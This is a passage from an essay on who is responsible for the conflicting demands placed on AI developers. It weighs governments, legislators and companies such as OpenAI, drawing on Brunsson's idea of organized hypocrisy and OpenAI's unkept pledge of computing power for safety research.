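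The groups making conflicting demands on AI developers are mostly not to blame for the gap, because the demands mostly come from different people and each makes sense on its own. A programmer who wants a faster model isn't at fault just because a stranger wants the AI race to slow down. A resident who wants both more services and lower taxes, by contrast, is asking her town for something impossible, and she bears some responsibility if it responds with empty talk.

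Governments are the exception, because the same officials often want both national advantage and public safety, and only they can pass a law that binds every developer. Brunsson notes that political organizations accept responsibility for events that arise when organizations built for action interact. The race between AI companies is such an event, and a president or legislator who rejects a common limit on the pace of AI development shares responsibility for the conflict that follows.

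Congress's responsibility doesn't reduce the companies' own. If two people could each have prevented an accident, each has to explain why they didn't. A company that lobbied against a strict law also has to answer for its part in the government's failure to pass one.

Above all, a company's constituencies aren't responsible for what it says. Investors wanted growth, but that never required OpenAI to promise a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The people who wanted that research wanted OpenAI to actually provide the computing power.
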